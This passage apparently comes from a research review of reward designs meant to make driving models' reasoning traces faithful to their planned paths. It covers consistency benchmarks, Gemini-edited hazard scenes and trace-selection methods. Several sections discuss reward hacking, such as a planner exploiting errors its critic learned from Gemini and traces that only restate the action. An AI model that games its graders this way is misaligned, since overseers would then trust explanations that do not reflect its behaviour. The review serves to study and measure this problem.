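| Judge | 4.282 | 57.5 | 76.9 | 89.9 | 97.4 | 78.3 | 64.8 |
| ADE-Reason | 5.546 | 25.0 | 45.7 | 67.5 | 95.2 | 51.6 | 38.0 |
| ADE-Swap | 4.196 | 43.9 | 55.6 | 75.5 | 95.6 | 73.4 | 58.3 |
| Pinocchio | 4.324 | 61.4 | 69.2 | 86.4 | 97.3 | 82.5 | 71.1 |

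Pinocchio's model had the highest overall consistency, and its ADE was only about 4 percent higher than the ADE of the model trained on trajectory error alone. The ranking was the same on about 15,000 held-out American scenes, but Pinocchio's lead over the judge shrank from 3.9 points to 2.4.

Training with a reward based only on trajectory error raised overall consistency by almost 16 points, even though that reward does not depend on the text. Most of the improvement came from the two checks that involve the trajectory. A better trajectory can fix mismatches in those checks without any improvement in the reasoning.

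The judge did better than Pinocchio on both scene checks, by 7.7 and 3.5 points. Foutter and colleagues attribute this to Pinocchio's lower accuracy on those checks. The judge also had an easier task, because it could compare the model's description with a reference description of the same street, while Pinocchio had to decide from the image alone.

Pinocchio beat NVIDIA's judge at matching the text to the path, but the comparison leaves out part of NVIDIA's method. NVIDIA combines its judge with a separate reward for agreement between reasoning and action. A model trained with both the judge and this reward might have matched Pinocchio on this measure.

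### Rewards based on the text's influence

ADE-Reason and ADE-Swap come closer to rewarding influence, because both measure how much the text changes the model's confidence in a path. ADE-Reason uses this formula, where x is the scene, c the trace and a the model's own path:

r = tanh(10 · [log p(a | c, x) − log p(a | x)])

The difference in brackets estimates the mutual information between trace and path, which Anwar and colleagues reward in language models. It has the weakness they noted, that a trace can raise the model's confidence just by quoting the path. A model can also raise the reward by becoming less confident when it has no trace.

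ADE-Reason's poor result may have a simpler cause, which is that the tanh function in its reward flattens out quickly. A difference of only 0.3 in the brackets already gives a reward of 0.995 out of 1. That difference is summed over every part of 24 waypoints, so it could easily exceed 0.3 in every attempt. All the attempts would then get nearly the same reward, and GRPO would have little to learn from.

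ADE-Swap most closely resembles the intervention test in the paper's definition of faithfulness, since it replaces the reasoning and measures the effect. Its consistency score was almost the same as the ADE model's. But the five checks don't test whether the reasoning influences the path, so they don't show whether ADE-Swap achieved its aim. Overwriting the text in each trained model and measuring the new path would test this, but the paper reports no such test for any of the models, including the one trained with Pinocchio.

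### Gemini as both labeler and grader

Gemini supplied both Pinocchio's training labels and the final grades. Where Gemini's standards are sound, a higher score is real progress. But if the critic learned a mistake from Gemini, the planner can learn to exploit it, and its final grade will rise as if it had improved.

On each check, Gemini disagreed with the human majority on 5 to 13 percent of the traces, which is more than Pinocchio's overall lead of 3.9 points over the judge. Random errors by Gemini would affect both models about equally, but any errors that the critic had learned would favor the model trained with that critic. The test set is large enough to rule out luck in the choice of scenes, but its size wouldn't remove such a bias.

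The human comparison was also done before RL, using traces from the critic's training data. RL changes what the planner writes, and these planners trained for four passes through the data with no penalty for moving away from the supervised model. They may have learned to exploit Gemini's leniency toward vague justifications, but the paper doesn't report whether the traces became shorter or vaguer.

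The judge-trained model also depends on Gemini, which wrote the reference traces for its reward. Even so, the 18-point gap between Pinocchio and the ADE model is probably too large to be entirely an artifact. Pinocchio's smaller lead over the judge-trained model needs confirmation from human graders who don't know which model produced each output.

### Hazards added to real scenes

To test responses to rare dangers, Foutter and colleagues took 66 of the German scenes and had Gemini 3.1 Pro add one hazard to each forward camera image. The hazards included fires, vehicles driving against traffic and fallen cyclists. The rest of the scene stayed the same, and each hazard had to follow believably from the previous two seconds.

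No human driver had faced these hazards, so there were no recorded paths for comparison. Gemini again served as the judge, receiving both images, the model's outputs for both, plots of the two paths and speeds, and a second-by-second table of the differences. It had to identify the hazard by comparing the images, then grade the reasoning, the path and their overall consistency from 0 to 2. Only a 2 counted as a success. The researchers had adjusted the wording of the instructions using separate scenes graded by people, but they don't report how often Gemini agreed with those people.

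The table adds the number of scenes that each percentage implies:

| Model | Reasoning responded | Path responded | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pinocchio | 18.2% (12) | 31.8% (21) | 7.6% (5) |
| Judge | 9.1% (6) | 21.2% (14) | 4.5% (3) |
| ADE | 16.7% (11) | 24.2% (16) | 4.5% (3) |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 16.9% (11) | 15.4% (10) | 4.6% (3) |

Alpamayo's percentages fit 65 scenes instead of 66, perhaps because Gemini could not grade one of them.

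The paper's headline claim is that Pinocchio's model was 1.6 times as responsive as Alpamayo. This is the ratio of 7.6 to 4.6 percent, or five successes against three. If each of the eight successes had been equally likely to come from either model, a split at least this uneven would happen about 73 percent of the time, so the result is almost no evidence that one model is better.

Pinocchio changed its path in response to the hazard in 21 scenes and Alpamayo in 10, a difference that is harder to attribute to chance. But the setup may have put Alpamayo at a disadvantage. Alpamayo normally uses several cameras, and the paper describes adding the hazard to only one forward image, so if the other images were unchanged, most of Alpamayo's input showed no hazard. The gap was smaller for the ADE model, which shares Pinocchio's design and starting point and changed its path in 16 scenes.

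The counts also don't suggest that training with Pinocchio made the path depend more on the text. The trained model's path responded correctly in 21 of the 66 scenes and its reasoning in 12. In at least nine scenes, then, the car reacted to the hazard even though the text failed to identify it correctly or failed to call for a reaction. If the two responses were unrelated, both would be correct in about 3.8 scenes (12 × 21 / 66), not far below the five overall successes.

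As in the blur tests, some of the path responses could be random variation, because the paper reports no second run on the unedited images.

Foutter and colleagues call the scores on this test a "directional signal" rather than a measure of driving ability. None of the models had trained on AI-generated images, and the researchers acknowledge that success was rare for every model.

### Evidence that rewards can strengthen the text's influence

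Rewarding agreement between a model's text and its path could make the text influence the path, even though the reward doesn't measure that influence. Suppose that at a yellow light a model writes "stop" in half of its attempts and "proceed" in the other half, while its path stops or continues at random regardless of the text. The text and path agree half the time. GRPO makes the matching attempts more likely. The model can learn to match every time by planning from the text, but it can also do so by always writing "stop" and always stopping, without the text influencing the path.

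The best evidence that this happens in practice comes from the text edits by Nguyen and colleagues, in which Alpamayo-1.5 responded more strongly to false reasoning than Alpamayo-R1 did. They credit Alpamayo-1.5's RL, which they say was designed specifically to improve the agreement between reasoning and action.

According to NVIDIA's announcement, Alpamayo-1.5 can take driving commands in ordinary language, such as "turn left in 200m". This difference between the two models may matter as much as their different backbones and training data, because learning to follow written commands could make a planner more responsive to words in general, including those in its own trace.

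The comparison shows that a model trained with RL can respond to the meaning of its text, but not that RL caused this. A much better experiment is now possible because NVIDIA has released scripts for training Alpamayo 1 with custom rewards. Researchers could train copies of the same model with and without an agreement reward, then insert the same false reasoning into both.

### Selecting reasoning that predicts the action

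Developers can also choose better reasoning before the final round of training, without a judge or a reward. Ganai, Luo and colleagues, in *Self-Supervised Bootstrapping of Action-Predictive Embodied Reasoning* (2026), start from the observation that much of what a robot could write is irrelevant to its next movement. Their method lets the model itself pick out the useful parts:

1. Other AI models write several kinds of text for each recorded action, such as a plan, a list of visible objects and a movement in words.
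2. The researchers combine random subsets of these texts and train one model on two tasks. It learns to write reasoning and then act, and it also learns to write reasoning after being given the correct action.
3. For each recorded action, the model uses the second skill to propose several candidate traces. A program weighs the candidates and picks one, with higher weights more likely to win.
4. The researchers train a new model on the chosen traces.

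The weight of a candidate trace c for a recorded action a in scene x is

w = p(c | x) · p(a | c, x) / q(c | x, a)

The top of the fraction is the probability that the model would write this reasoning without knowing the action, times the probability that it would then choose the right action. The bottom is the probability of writing the same reasoning in hindsight. In an invented example, a robot has to put a pepper in a basket:

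| Candidate trace | p(c given x) | p(a given c, x) | q(c given x, a) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Go to the pepper. Move left." | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| A list of every visible object | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| An exact account of the recorded motion | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.03 |

The program would pick the short instruction about two-thirds of the time. The exact account makes the action easy to predict, but the model could hardly have written it without already knowing the action. This is a useful safeguard against text that only describes a known action, which is a weakness of both the usual training labels and ADE-Reason.

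Ganai and colleagues prove that these weights, on average, favor kinds of text that bring the model's predicted actions closer to the recorded ones. Their models had 28 percent higher success at manipulation and a 21 percent lower score on a measure of driving collisions than models that wrote every kind of text.

In one test on the simulated LIBERO-90 tasks, when the method could select only from lists of visible objects, the share of traces that listed only task-relevant objects rose from 0.03 percent to more than 25 percent. When it could select from all types of text, the traces became about half as long. It favored gripper positions and short labels for sub-tasks and movements, and tended to drop the sentences explaining the reasons for those sub-tasks and movements.

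That preference matters for anyone who wants to use the text as an explanation, because "Move left" may affect the arm without explaining why it should move left. The weights do measure how the text changes the model's own predictions, which is closer to a test of influence than a judge's grade is. But they measure this in the model that selects the traces, and the newly trained model could still learn to act from the images alone.

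### A reasoning reward that was never fairly tested

A more direct method, developed for language models and called RLPR, rewards a trace only if it makes the correct answer more probable. In the Stanford course report *Reward Design for Reinforcement-Learning Fine-Tuning of Navigation Policies*, Wang tried to adapt RLPR to driving, using a supervised model and training code from collaborators.

This model writes its path one digit at a time, so the probability of the exact digits is a poor guide to whether a path is close. If the correct coordinate is 3.69 meters, 3.70 is almost right but has two wrong digits, while 9.69 is 6 meters off and has only one. Wang tried two substitutes: the probability density of the recorded path, estimated by a small added network, and the probability that the model's waypoints would fall within 10 centimeters of the recorded ones.

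Neither reward lowered the average error on 2,000 American scenes, which was 6.33 meters before RL, 6.40 with the density reward and 6.37 with the 10-centimeter reward. Rewarding low trajectory error directly gave 6.08 meters. Each average has a standard error of about 0.10 meters. Every run covered only about a ninth of one pass through the training data, so the models had hardly changed.

Wang concluded that the two reasoning rewards "were never fairly tested." The density network had learned from internal states the model produced without reasoning. When the model reasoned first, its states differed from those in the network's training data, and the network's error rose from 6.5 to 31 meters. The 10-centimeter limit was far too strict because most of the shifts that reasoning caused in the predictions fell outside it.

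The reasoning also had little effect on driving, so a reward had little to strengthen. On the 336 scenes where the model wrote a full path both with and without reasoning, the errors were 6.840 and 6.841 meters. An initial comparison gave a much larger error with reasoning (6.33 meters) than without (4.31 meters), but it was misleading. Without reasoning, the model often stopped before writing all 24 waypoints, and the scoring program ignored the missing ones, which are the hardest to predict.

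Wang's simplest reasoning reward compared the error with reasoning against the error of a path planned without it:

r = ADE_without − ADE_with

Rewarding the reduction in error from reasoning did about as well as rewarding low error directly, at 6.10 meters. The two rewards are equivalent under GRPO, though Wang treats them as separate ideas that tied. The path without reasoning is the same for every attempt at a scene, so ADE_without is a constant, and subtracting the group's average removes it, leaving only the reward for low error.

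Training longer or on better reasoning data would not fix this. GRPO can reward the text's contribution only if the comparison differs from one attempt to the next. One way to do this is to score each attempt's own path twice, once with its text and once with different text. ADE-Swap does this, but it rewards any text the path depends on, whether or not the text is true.
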